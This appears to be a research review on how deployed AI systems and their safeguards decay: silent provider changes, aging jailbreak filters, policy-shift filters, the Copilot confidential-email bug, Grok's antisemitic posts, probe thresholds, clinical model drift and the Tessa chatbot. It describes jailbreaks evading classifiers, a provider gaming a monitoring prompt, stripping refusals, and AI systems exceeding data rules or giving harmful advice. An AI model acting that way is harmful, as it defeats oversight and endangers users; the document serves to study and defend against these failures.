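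Researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 were on free endpoints whose paid versions changed as well, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The published weights do not change, but many companies host the same model, and each chooses its own hardware, software and precision. Most of the endpoints also belonged to such hosts, which accounts for part of the imbalance. OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own proprietary models, had one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years of monitoring (an endpoint-year is one endpoint monitored for one year). The other eight providers had 36 in 33.1 endpoint-years, about ten times the rate. OpenAI had none, although the strict threshold could have hidden smaller changes.

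The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Log probabilities are often unavailable. When the researchers tested OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, only 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) returned them. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompt and answer it consistently, though this would damage its reputation if anyone found out.

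### Detection from text alone

In February 2026, members of the same group published *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues), which describes a method that needs only the model's text output. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely reply.

The method uses the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens. With two candidates, the probability of choosing the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the first token's lead in the model's raw scores and T is the temperature. If the two are tied, d is 0 and each has a 50% chance, however low the temperature. If a tiny change to the model then gives the first token a lead of 0.01, its probability rises to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. On an ordinary prompt, where the lead might go from 2 to 2.01, the first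 token would be chosen practically every time both before and after, so the outputs wouldn't reveal the change.

Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. This is probably because computers round numbers and calculations fluctuate between requests. To find ties, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. They then send each selected prompt 50 times to measure its normal mix of answers. Later checks use five of these prompts, three times each. A single prompt would raise too many false alarms, because a prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time.

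In tests on altered open models, this method reached an accuracy score of 0.90, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 and reached 0.88. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They detected changes at eight endpoints. Together AI, which hosts one of the eight, confirmed the change in its public changelog. On 29 January it began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

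Two of the largest providers have since made the method harder to use. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026. Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October, and on older versions its recent models reject any value except the default. Reasoning models can also be a problem, because a provider that hides the model's reasoning also hides the first token, which the method needs.

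### What an alarm means

Both methods can raise an alarm over a change that makes no difference to users. On one endpoint in the 2025 survey, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Better safety training, a cheaper copy of the model or deliberate tampering could all trigger the same alarm, and nobody can tell from the size of the statistic which has happened. Chauvin and colleagues therefore intend tracking as a cheap first check that prompts a closer investigation. After an alarm, the hospital would still have to put its own dosing questions to the model and have a pharmacist check the answers.

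Both methods can also miss harmful changes. They send a new, very short prompt each time, so neither could have found the Claude Code bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour. The routing error of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, 24 hourly checks would have missed it completely on about four days out of five, assuming requests were misrouted independently.

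## How do guardrails stop working when nobody has switched them off?

Operators rely on guardrails to limit harm when a model, document or tool goes wrong, but guardrails decay too. A filter can check every request with its settings unchanged and still let through what it should stop, or block what it should allow, because people have found new ways to misuse the model or the operator has changed its policy. An update to the surrounding software may also stop a rule from working or bring back an old instruction. Because most guardrails act only when something harmful turns up, the fault can stay hidden until then unless someone tests for it.

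### A filter trained on last year's misuse

Many guardrails are classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One common kind screens for jailbreaks, messages worded so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that operators of these classifiers assume future messages will resemble the ones used to set the classifier up. This assumption fails for jailbreaks because people write new ones as providers train models to resist the old ones.

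Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how quickly a filter ages. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests, all dated between February and December 2023. The ordinary requests came from real conversations with chatbots. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online communities, and the researchers confirmed them by hand. They drew the other 3,000 from archived copies of a website where people voted on jailbreaks, taking ten for each day and favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing totals. Most of the jailbreaks in the dataset are therefore an estimate of what people were using on a given day.

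The researchers trained a filter on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. With the filter set to flag 0.1% of ordinary requests by mistake, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

They then retrained the filter every week, either with labels from people or with the filter's own verdicts. These are the average shares of jailbreaks missed:

| Filter | Missed when 1% of ordinary requests are flagged | Missed when 0.1% are flagged |
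|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The stricter setting matters because ordinary requests far outnumber jailbreaks. A service that receives 100,000 ordinary requests a day would wrongly flag 1,000 of them at a 1% false-positive rate and 100 at 0.1%.

### Learning from its own mistakes

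Retraining a filter on its own classifications takes almost no human labour. Each week the current filter classifies the new messages, and the results become training data for the next version. In this dataset, the wording of jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each week's filter could detect nearly all of the new ones.

When a filter is retrained on its own labels, a jailbreak it missed enters the training data marked as harmless and can train the next version to let similar messages through. Piet and colleagues saw signs of this when they began with one week of human labels instead of a month. With filters set to flag 1% of ordinary requests, one that was never retrained missed 2.0% of jailbreaks. Filters retrained on their own labels did worse, missing 2.5% when retrained weekly, 3.3% monthly and 3.7% every two months. Retraining on human labels kept the figure at 0.2% or 0.3%. The researchers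 ran each test only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. At a stricter setting, weekly retraining on the filter's own labels did help, though much less than human labels did.

Self-training also depends on gradual change. The researchers tested their continuously updated filter on jailbreaks produced by two automated methods that did not appear in the dataset. Of the jailbreaks that got a harmful answer, the filter caught only 10% from one method and 14% from the other.

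A second system caught 51% and 79% of them because it looks at what a message does rather than how it is worded. When a message produces a harmful answer, the system tests whether the same wording also gets a model to answer other harmful requests. It missed more of the familiar jailbreaks than the updated filter did, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it alongside the filter to flag new kinds of jailbreak for human analysts.

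These figures describe one kind of filter in 2023. The study left out jailbreaks spread over several messages and assumed attackers did not know about the filter. Attackers who can test their messages against a filter may get past it much sooner.

### New policy, old verdicts

Piet and colleagues assumed that the correct label for a message never changes, so a jailbreak in March is still a jailbreak in December. But the correct label can change when an operator changes its rules. Suppose the hospital lets all staff ask its medicines assistant about children's doses, then decides that only pharmacists may ask. The filter should now block a nurse's question that it correctly allowed the day before.

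*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image filters can follow such changes. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, combines 265 images with 28 policies to make 2,000 test cases. For example, an anatomical photograph should pass under a policy that permits nudity only in medical or educational material, but fail under a family-safety policy that blocks all nudity. Each model received the image together with the policies in force.

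Accuracy alone may not reveal that a filter ignores the policy, because a filter that blocks every image will still be right about half the time. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a "policy shift score" from pairs of cases with the same image but opposite correct verdicts. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly, so blocking everything would score 0 and tossing a coin would score about 25 out of 100.

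| Model | Accuracy | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (specialised filter) | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B (specialised filter) | 51.6% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |

Both specialised filters did worse than random guessing on the policy shift score, which suggests that they usually classified an image the same way regardless of the policy. An operator who rewrote the policy given to such a filter would change its decisions very little.

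Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftGuard-7B to fix this. Its training includes pairs in which one policy permits an image and another blocks it, and penalizes the model unless it rates the image as clearly more unsafe under the blocking policy. The model takes about 0.16 seconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for Gemini, which matters for a filter that runs before every answer. But its accuracy fell from 86.3% on the types of policy it had trained on to 69.9% on new ones, while people scored about 89% on both. An operator would still have to test the filter after each policy change.

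The benchmark compares different policies but does not follow a real organisation as it revises its rules. It covers only still images and policies written mainly in English. Providers have since released newer general models than the three it tested.

### Filters that read the policy

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment lag" for the time between a new safety requirement and the release of a filter retrained to meet it. A filter that reads a written policy each time it judges a message could remove most of this delay, because the operator would only have to edit the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way.

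CourtGuard, the system that Suleymanov and colleagues built, adds retrieval and a debate:

1. It searches a store of policy documents for the passages most relevant to the answer under review.
2. One model argues that the answer is dangerous and another defends it, normally for two rounds. Both must base their arguments on the retrieved passages.
3. A third model, the judge, rates the answer from 1 to 3 for breaches of policy and from 1 to 3 for practical danger.
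4. The system adds the two ratings. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

On eight sets of safety tests, the best version of CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-safeguard and 86% for WildGuard, a conventional trained filter. Reading the policy therefore gained little where the definition of harm was familiar. It was more useful for an unfamiliar task, detecting vandalism in Wikipedia. With a vandalism policy in place of the safety policy, CourtGuard correctly classified 90 of 100 edits without retraining.

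This flexibility requires more computation and maintenance. With two rounds of debate, CourtGuard needs five model replies to check one answer, and the operator has another set of documents to maintain. If the hospital revised its policy on children's doses but left the old version in the store, CourtGuard could accurately quote and enforce the old rule.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

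A rule can also fail because the surrounding software does not apply it. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an assistant that can search a worker's emails and documents. A customer can set a data loss prevention rule that tells Copilot not to process anything labelled "Confidential". Early in 2026, Copilot summarised some labelled emails despite such rules.

Microsoft's notice to customers, which Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes, blamed a "code issue". It let Copilot pick up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Office365ITPros and The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* give these dates:

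| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem, according to Office365ITPros |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues a service alert, and identifies the code issue and begins to deploy a fix within three hours of logging it |
| 10 February | The fix is still reaching customers |
| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting some of those affected |
| 19 February | Microsoft is still monitoring the fix in the remaining systems |

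Microsoft said the problem had been ongoing since 21 January, but The Stack could not establish whether that was when a faulty update went out or when users first complained. Either way, Microsoft took much longer to recognise the fault than to find its cause.

Microsoft told The Stack that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, because the users had written the emails themselves. It said its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the emails. It did not answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had leaked within organisations.

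Microsoft's defence concerns who could open the emails, but the customers' rule was meant to keep labelled text out of Copilot whoever was asking. When that rule fails, a worker who asks Copilot to summarise a project could paste confidential details from the summary into an unlabelled document without realising where they came from. The rule existed to prevent this, though there is no public evidence that it happened.

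It is also unclear whether this was decay, because the guardrail may never have fully worked. Office365ITPros noted that the fault might have existed from the beginning or arrived with a later change, and called on Microsoft to publish a report that would settle the question.

A simple test would have exposed the fault. An Office365ITPros writer sent an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. The fix had arrived by then, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. Microsoft had listed the writer's own organisation as affected, but the writer learned of the problem only from a reader's comment.

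### Old instructions in Grok

On 8 July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on X and praised Adolf Hitler, sometimes without provocation. Its maker, xAI, blamed the incident on a bad update. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission and Turkey blocked some access to Grok, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI published an explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, engineers updated code that prepares the input for Grok on X. The update unexpectedly added a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that xAI no longer intended to use. They remained active for 16 hours, until the company disabled the chatbot.

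xAI's engineers ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible and identified three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to disregard its "core values" in some circumstances and to reinforce hate speech that was already in a conversation. The newer instructions were still in place, but the old ones undermined them.

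An unofficial copy of the full statement, xAI's *groks instructies* (2025), describes the company's usual tests. Staff evaluate a new model by itself, then with Grok's system prompt and tools. xAI did not explain why these tests failed to catch the update. Afterwards it deleted the old instructions, simulated the posts that had triggered the worst replies, and added further monitoring and checks before release.

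The returning instructions may not have been the whole cause. NPR reported that xAI had added a different instruction to the system prompt over the preceding weekend, directing Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it on 8 July. This instruction was added deliberately, and it does not appear in xAI's list of the ones that returned by accident.

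Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, doubted that a system prompt could explain the behaviour. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Messing called a change in training more likely and said that a company should not rely on a prompt to prevent such posts. Messing would have expected a separate filter for hate speech. Messing made these comments before xAI gave its full explanation.

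The timing fits xAI's account fairly well, since the posts that caused the outcry appeared within hours of the update. xAI also stated that no other service using its Grok models was affected, which would be evidence against a change in training as the cause. *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reported that users could still talk to Grok privately after the company froze its public account. But almost all the evidence about the cause comes from xAI. The weekend instruction may also have made the effect of the old ones worse, in which case the incident was partly decay and partly the result of a decision.

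### A threshold set for an earlier model

Many filters score each request, and the application blocks any request that scores above a threshold the operator chose. Some of these filters are probes, small classifiers that use the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a request. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already produced those numbers. But an update to the model changes the numbers, so the same request may get a different score.

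Suppose the hospital runs its own model with a probe that scores each request for harm, and a filter blocks anything above 0.80. Of 1,000 harmless questions, 50 score above that threshold, so the filter wrongly blocks 5%. If an update raises every score by 0.05, the filter will also block harmless questions that used to score between 0.75 and 0.80. If the update lowers every score by 0.05, harmful requests that used to score 0.82 will get through. In both cases the probe still ranks the requests in the same order, and nobody has changed the threshold.

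*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes an earlier study that found this pattern. In that study, researchers set a threshold to produce 5% false alarms on one version of a model and kept it for later versions. The probe still ranked inputs well, but the threshold no longer produced the 5% rate. The mismatch was smaller when the starting model had already been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

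To correct this, the operator can keep a set of harmless requests, score them again after each update and reset the threshold so that the false-alarm rate returns to its previous level. According to the same study, this works only if the requests come from the population for which the operator originally validated the threshold. A hospital would need questions from its own doctors and nurses, because general chatbot conversations could give the wrong threshold.

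*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested filters that classify embeddings. Shifting the embeddings by about 1% to 2% made the filters' accuracy collapse, although their confidence scores remained high. A new threshold cannot repair a filter that no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the paper recommends retraining the filter with every model update.

The two studies tested different kinds of filter, and the embedding study simulated updates with artificial changes, while the probe study used updated models. The embedding study argues that real updates would do more damage than its simulation, but the stable rankings in the probe study suggest that this is not always so. An operator can find out which repair a filter needs by running labelled examples through it after an update. If harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, a new threshold may be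 enough.

Operators that use a provider's filter have a similar problem, since the provider may update the filter itself. According to an unofficial copy of OpenAI's moderation guide, the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, and customers may need to recalibrate any rules of their own that rely on its scores.

### Refusals lost in fine-tuning

A model's own refusals are also a guardrail, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) can weaken them. A hospital might fine-tune an open model on its medical notes to teach it their style. This changes weights that produce both the model's style and its refusals, and nothing in the notes trains the model to keep refusing.

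In 2024 Volkov described how to strip a model of its safety training. Suleymanov and colleagues cite this as evidence that light fine-tuning can remove refusals, and conclude that operators need guardrails outside the model. Because the removal was deliberate, it shows how fragile refusals can be but not how often ordinary fine-tuning weakens them by accident.

An outside filter may not be independent of the model, however. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* found that instruction tuning and training on human feedback, which improve a model's own behaviour, could make embedding-based filters less robust. If the hospital's filter were a probe attached to its fine-tuned model, one round of training could both weaken the model's refusals and make the filter less reliable. A filter that reads only the text of questions and answers would not have this weakness. With either filter, the hospital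 would have to repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning, because the provider's original results describe a model that the hospital no longer runs.

### Blocking too much

A guardrail that blocks legitimate requests is also faulty. The hospital's assistant can't help a nurse who asks about dressing a wound if the filter blocks the question.

While testing jailbreak filters, Piet and colleagues compared six ways of detecting harmful answers and chose OpenAI's moderation service, which was the most accurate and had the lowest false-alarm rate, 1.14%. It still flagged some harmless material, including conversations with words such as "wound", "abuse" and "harm". At that rate, it would block about 23 answers a day from a hospital assistant that gave 2,000 harmless ones. The number could be higher, since hospital staff use such words far more often than the general public.

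OpenAI's *Moderation*, the current guide to its moderation service, warns that a refusal or another safe response may trigger a flag. If a patient asked for a lethal dose and the assistant declined and offered a crisis line number, a filter that reacted to the subject could block the number along with the refusal.

Over-blocking can also develop over time. A threshold can become too low relative to the scores, as with the hospital's probe, or an operator can relax a policy while its filter still enforces the old version. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a health company that decides to allow general wellness advice but still refuses to diagnose. A filter trained to stop all critical medical questions may keep blocking that advice.

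Users may complain when a filter blocks their question, but nobody complains about a harmful request that got through unnoticed. An operator that adjusts its filter only in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it, even if the filter already misses more harmful requests than it did when it was new.

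## How fast do deployed systems decay, and when does that endanger people?

No study has established a general rate of decay for AI systems. The longest records are for predictive models, which use a fixed list of inputs to calculate a number, such as a patient's risk of dying or tomorrow's temperature. Some of these models got worse over years, some became unmanageable within weeks and some hardly changed. Records for systems built on language models are shorter and harder to interpret. The danger to people also depends on what they use a system for and whether they would notice a mistake.

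### Simulated ageing in 128 models

The often-repeated figure of 91% comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues' *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They paired each of four standard kinds of predictive model with each of 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. The datasets covered weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 shares.

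For each pair, Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, a model learned from one year of data and made predictions for a randomly chosen later period. They divided its mean squared error in that period (the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes) by its error at the time of training. If the error rose from 4 to 6, the ratio would be 1.5. They found that performance degraded with age in 91% of the pairs.

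The 91% figure doesn't show how fast or how much the models declined. It comes from simulations with old data, and none of the models was a language model. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, warns that 91% is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes.

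Individual results varied widely. Some models' errors stayed almost the same for several years, while others grew gradually. One neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, but a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. Some errors rose and fell every year, even when the model was predicting a delay of less than an hour. In other cases, the typical error stayed low, but the gap between the best and worst results widened.

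An average would hide these differences. If ten systems start with the same error and only one changes, tripling its error, the average rises by 20%, although no system changed by that amount. A yearly average can also hide a seasonal problem, and a check run every January can miss errors that peak in July.

### Gradual loss of calibration

A medical risk score should give higher risks to patients who are more likely to fall ill or die, which statisticians call discrimination. Its percentages should also match what happens, which is called calibration. Among 100 patients with a predicted 10% risk of death, about ten should die. A score that doubled every patient's risk would still rank them correctly, but its calibration would be poor.

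Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe this problem in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, using data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start of that period, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its ability to rank patients by risk did not steadily decline. The patients had become older on average, which raised their predicted risk.

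Poorer calibration can be partly a sign of success. If doctors use a score to find high-risk patients and then prevent some of their deaths, the score's original predictions will look too high.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in daily use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during that time. In the table, a discrimination score of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means random. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme.

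| System | Discrimination before use; in the first six months; later | Calibration slope before use; in the first six months; later |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of sudden deterioration | 0.82; 0.81; 0.78 | 1.01; 0.88; 0.71 |
| Risk of sepsis | 0.80; 0.79; 0.75 | 0.99; 0.86; 0.69 |
| Support for diagnosis | 0.84; 0.83; 0.82 | 1.02; 0.93; 0.85 |
| Risk of a bad outcome, from scans | 0.86; 0.83; 0.79 | 1.03; 0.95; 0.89 |

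In the first two systems, calibration worsened within months while discrimination barely changed. A hospital that measured only discrimination would have noticed the problem late. But discrimination fell most in the scan-based system, so calibration is not always the better warning.

Poorer calibration correlated more strongly with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, for example, recent vital signs and laboratory results were increasingly unavailable when the model made its prediction. These correlations come from one organisation and do not prove that missing data caused the decline.

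*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, used to choose patients with chronic illnesses for follow-up by nurses. After March 2023, laboratories began using a new test kit for LDH, an enzyme in the blood. The new kit gradually changed the values that reached the model. Clalit detected the change because it was monitoring the model's inputs.

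### Sudden changes during the pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Nurses had reported receiving too many alerts, and the hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient only three to four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

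Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The case is therefore better evidence that the alerts became a burden than that the predictions got worse. Wong and colleagues name dataset shift, a change in the data a model receives, as a possible cause. They cite a 2021 article by Finlayson and colleagues. Kopanitsa quotes that article as calling such shifts in medicine "the rule rather than the exception".

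The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score to predict which of its more than five million primary care patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In a larger study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) measured the score's errors by applying its original formula to patient records from 2016 to 2020. They found no significant decline in performance between 2016 and 2018, but it worsened around the start of the pandemic.

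In 2016, 18.3% of the veterans whom the score placed in the highest-risk tenth went into hospital or died within 90 days. By 2020 the figure had fallen to 14.3%, which meant about 18,288 more false alarms. Yet overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years. Fewer veterans went into hospital or died in the later period, so the score made more correct low-risk predictions, which offset the drop in correct high-risk ones.

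### Models that stayed stable

Other models went through the pandemic without a clear decline. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested six models at two German hospitals. The models predicted delirium, sepsis or sudden kidney injury and were trained on records ending in 2017 or 2018. On records up to 2021, their discrimination did not differ significantly from year to year, and the number of alerts did not surge. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but this did not measurably affect how useful the models were for decisions.

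The researchers tested models they had built themselves, and a few years may be too short to reveal slow decay. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* covers a longer gap. Its sepsis model was trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period.

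### Systems built on language models

These records may be a poor guide to language models. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that a predictive model gets worse because the population it learned from changes. A general language model did not learn its medical tasks from one hospital's patients, so operators cannot assume that it will decline in the same way. Kellogg and colleagues still expect its performance to vary with outdated knowledge, different prompts and changes in how people use it, but they argue this without measuring how fast performance changes.

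Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested how changes in what users ask affect language models. They fine-tuned three small open models on real conversations that took place with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. One version of each model was trained only on earlier prompts, while another could also learn from prompts up to the test period. When GPT-4o compared their answers, the version with older data lost 44% of the comparisons, won 37% and tied the rest. The gap tended to grow as the data got older.

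The models in the study lost an average of 73% of comparisons, which does not mean that their quality fell by 73%. This headline figure covers tests across regions and user groups as well as over time. In the region and user-group tests, the models lost about 88% of comparisons. By the study's main measure, prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between time periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high between user groups. The amount of change in the prompts therefore cannot explain the losses by itself.

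In another test, reported in *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, researchers fine-tuned small models on radiology reports from 2017 and scored them on reports from 2018 to 2022, in 90-day periods. The score combined missed fractures and false alarms, and the best possible score was 1. With ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest model averaged 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.100 between periods, so a single 90-day check could have misrepresented its usual performance.

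When a model is rented, its measured performance over time also reflects any changes the provider makes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, reports that GPT-4 got worse at radiology questions over time. Such results show what customers experienced, but not whether the cause was ageing or an update by the provider.

Some widely shared figures have even less support. tianpan.co's *The Six-Month Cliff* (2026) states that retrieval systems lose roughly a third of their effective accuracy within 90 days because their information becomes outdated. It attributes this figure to "one analysis" without naming it, and no study behind it can be traced. A single rate would be surprising anyway, because Mansoor and colleagues found that web pages on some subjects change within hours and others over weeks.

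AgentStatus, a monitoring service, reports that 88% of about 6,200 AI agents "started giving worse answers" at least once in 30 days. Its detector compared each agent with its own recent average and raised 1.1 million alarms about correctness across 5,475 agents. That is about 200 alarms per agent in a month, too many for each to mark a lasting decline, so the 88% figure measures how many agents fluctuated and can't be used as a rate of decay.

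### A planning system that succeeded and then collapsed

Statistics on models leave out much of what happens inside an organisation. Gorman built a system to forecast demand and recommend how a company should use its capacity, and describes it in *The Fifth Column*, a column in a journal of INFORMS, the professional association for operations research (Gorman, 2026). A formal audit found that the system saved more than 20 times its development cost in the first year.

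The system ran without interruption for more than two years, and the people responsible for it gradually turned to other work. The company also kept adding features that each seemed reasonable but together made the recommendations too complicated for users to trace. Then a recession reduced demand, and the company let Gorman go to save money. That left nobody at the company who understood why the system made its recommendations.

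By then, several of its assumptions were wrong. It kept predicting too much demand, and nobody was monitoring the forecasts. It treated capacity as scarce when the company had plenty, and new contracts had changed the costs and incentives it was supposed to account for. Users lost confidence, and the company shut the system down and returned to its old rules of thumb.

The column is one developer's unusually frank account. Gorman removed details that would identify the industry and gives no measurements of the decline. Gorman points out that organisations rarely publish their failures, so published cases probably make systems look more durable than they are.

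### When lost quality becomes dangerous

The same loss of quality can be harmless in one task and dangerous in another. If the hospital's medicines assistant gives last year's opening hours for the pharmacy, a nurse makes an unnecessary trip, but if it gives last year's dose of a blood thinner, a patient may bleed. The risk is greatest where a number triggers an action. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy when a patient's risk of serious prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the score now shows twice the true risk, patients whose true risk is 5% will have biopsies they don't need.

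Danger also grows when users stop checking. Kellogg and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and of users losing the skills needed to spot its errors. Months of correct answers can encourage this by giving a doctor little reason to look up the next one. Gorman describes users who either follow recommendations they cannot evaluate or override any that seem odd. But frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore a correct warning.

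Several faults at once can defeat safeguards that would stop any one of them. Suppose the hospital's assistant retrieves an old guideline with a dose that is now too high. The output filter should block the answer, but if the hospital took the filter's maximum doses from the same guideline, the filter will let the dose through every time. One missed update has then caused both faults, and only the doctor can still catch the error.

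### The Tessa chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. The company Cass ran it as a free service. Researchers had developed Tessa with NEDA funding, and the version they tested could give only a limited set of prewritten replies. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* describes how people write such conversations by hand and refine them over time.

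In 2022 Cass made a "systems upgrade" that included generative AI, which let the chatbot Tessa write new answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Thompson told TheWrap that the arrangement had left "zero opportunity for generative programming". If Cass did not tell NEDA, the charity was relying on a description of Tessa that had been out of date for months.

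One earlier warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder organisation sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks and discouraged "unhealthy" ones. Rauws said this was prewritten text, but a leader of the original research team denied writing it. Rauws also described a problem in early 2023 that did involve the generative feature. Thompson did not know which incident Rauws meant.

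On 31 March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and expand its use of Tessa. It later said that these were separate decisions and that it had never meant Tessa to replace human contact, but the closure would still leave people looking for help with one fewer way to talk to a person.

In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot, Tessa. It suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. A focus on weight loss can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving screenshots from Maxwell.

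The cause is still partly in dispute. NEDA first blamed "bad actors", and Cass had reported unusual activity that might have been an attack. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Thompson said NEDA had seen nothing like the weight-loss advice among Tessa's 5,289 users. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was ever purely rule-based, because the original version also included a proprietary AI algorithm. It quotes Tessa replying "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" to a user who had described hating their appearance and having no friends.

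The upgrade was therefore probably not the source of every bad answer, but it removed the limit the researchers had relied on for safety. Michigan Public does not report that anyone was harmed by following Tessa's advice. Maxwell was testing the chatbot and knew enough to recognise the danger, but someone who came to it for help might not have.

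## How often should a system and its safeguards be tested?

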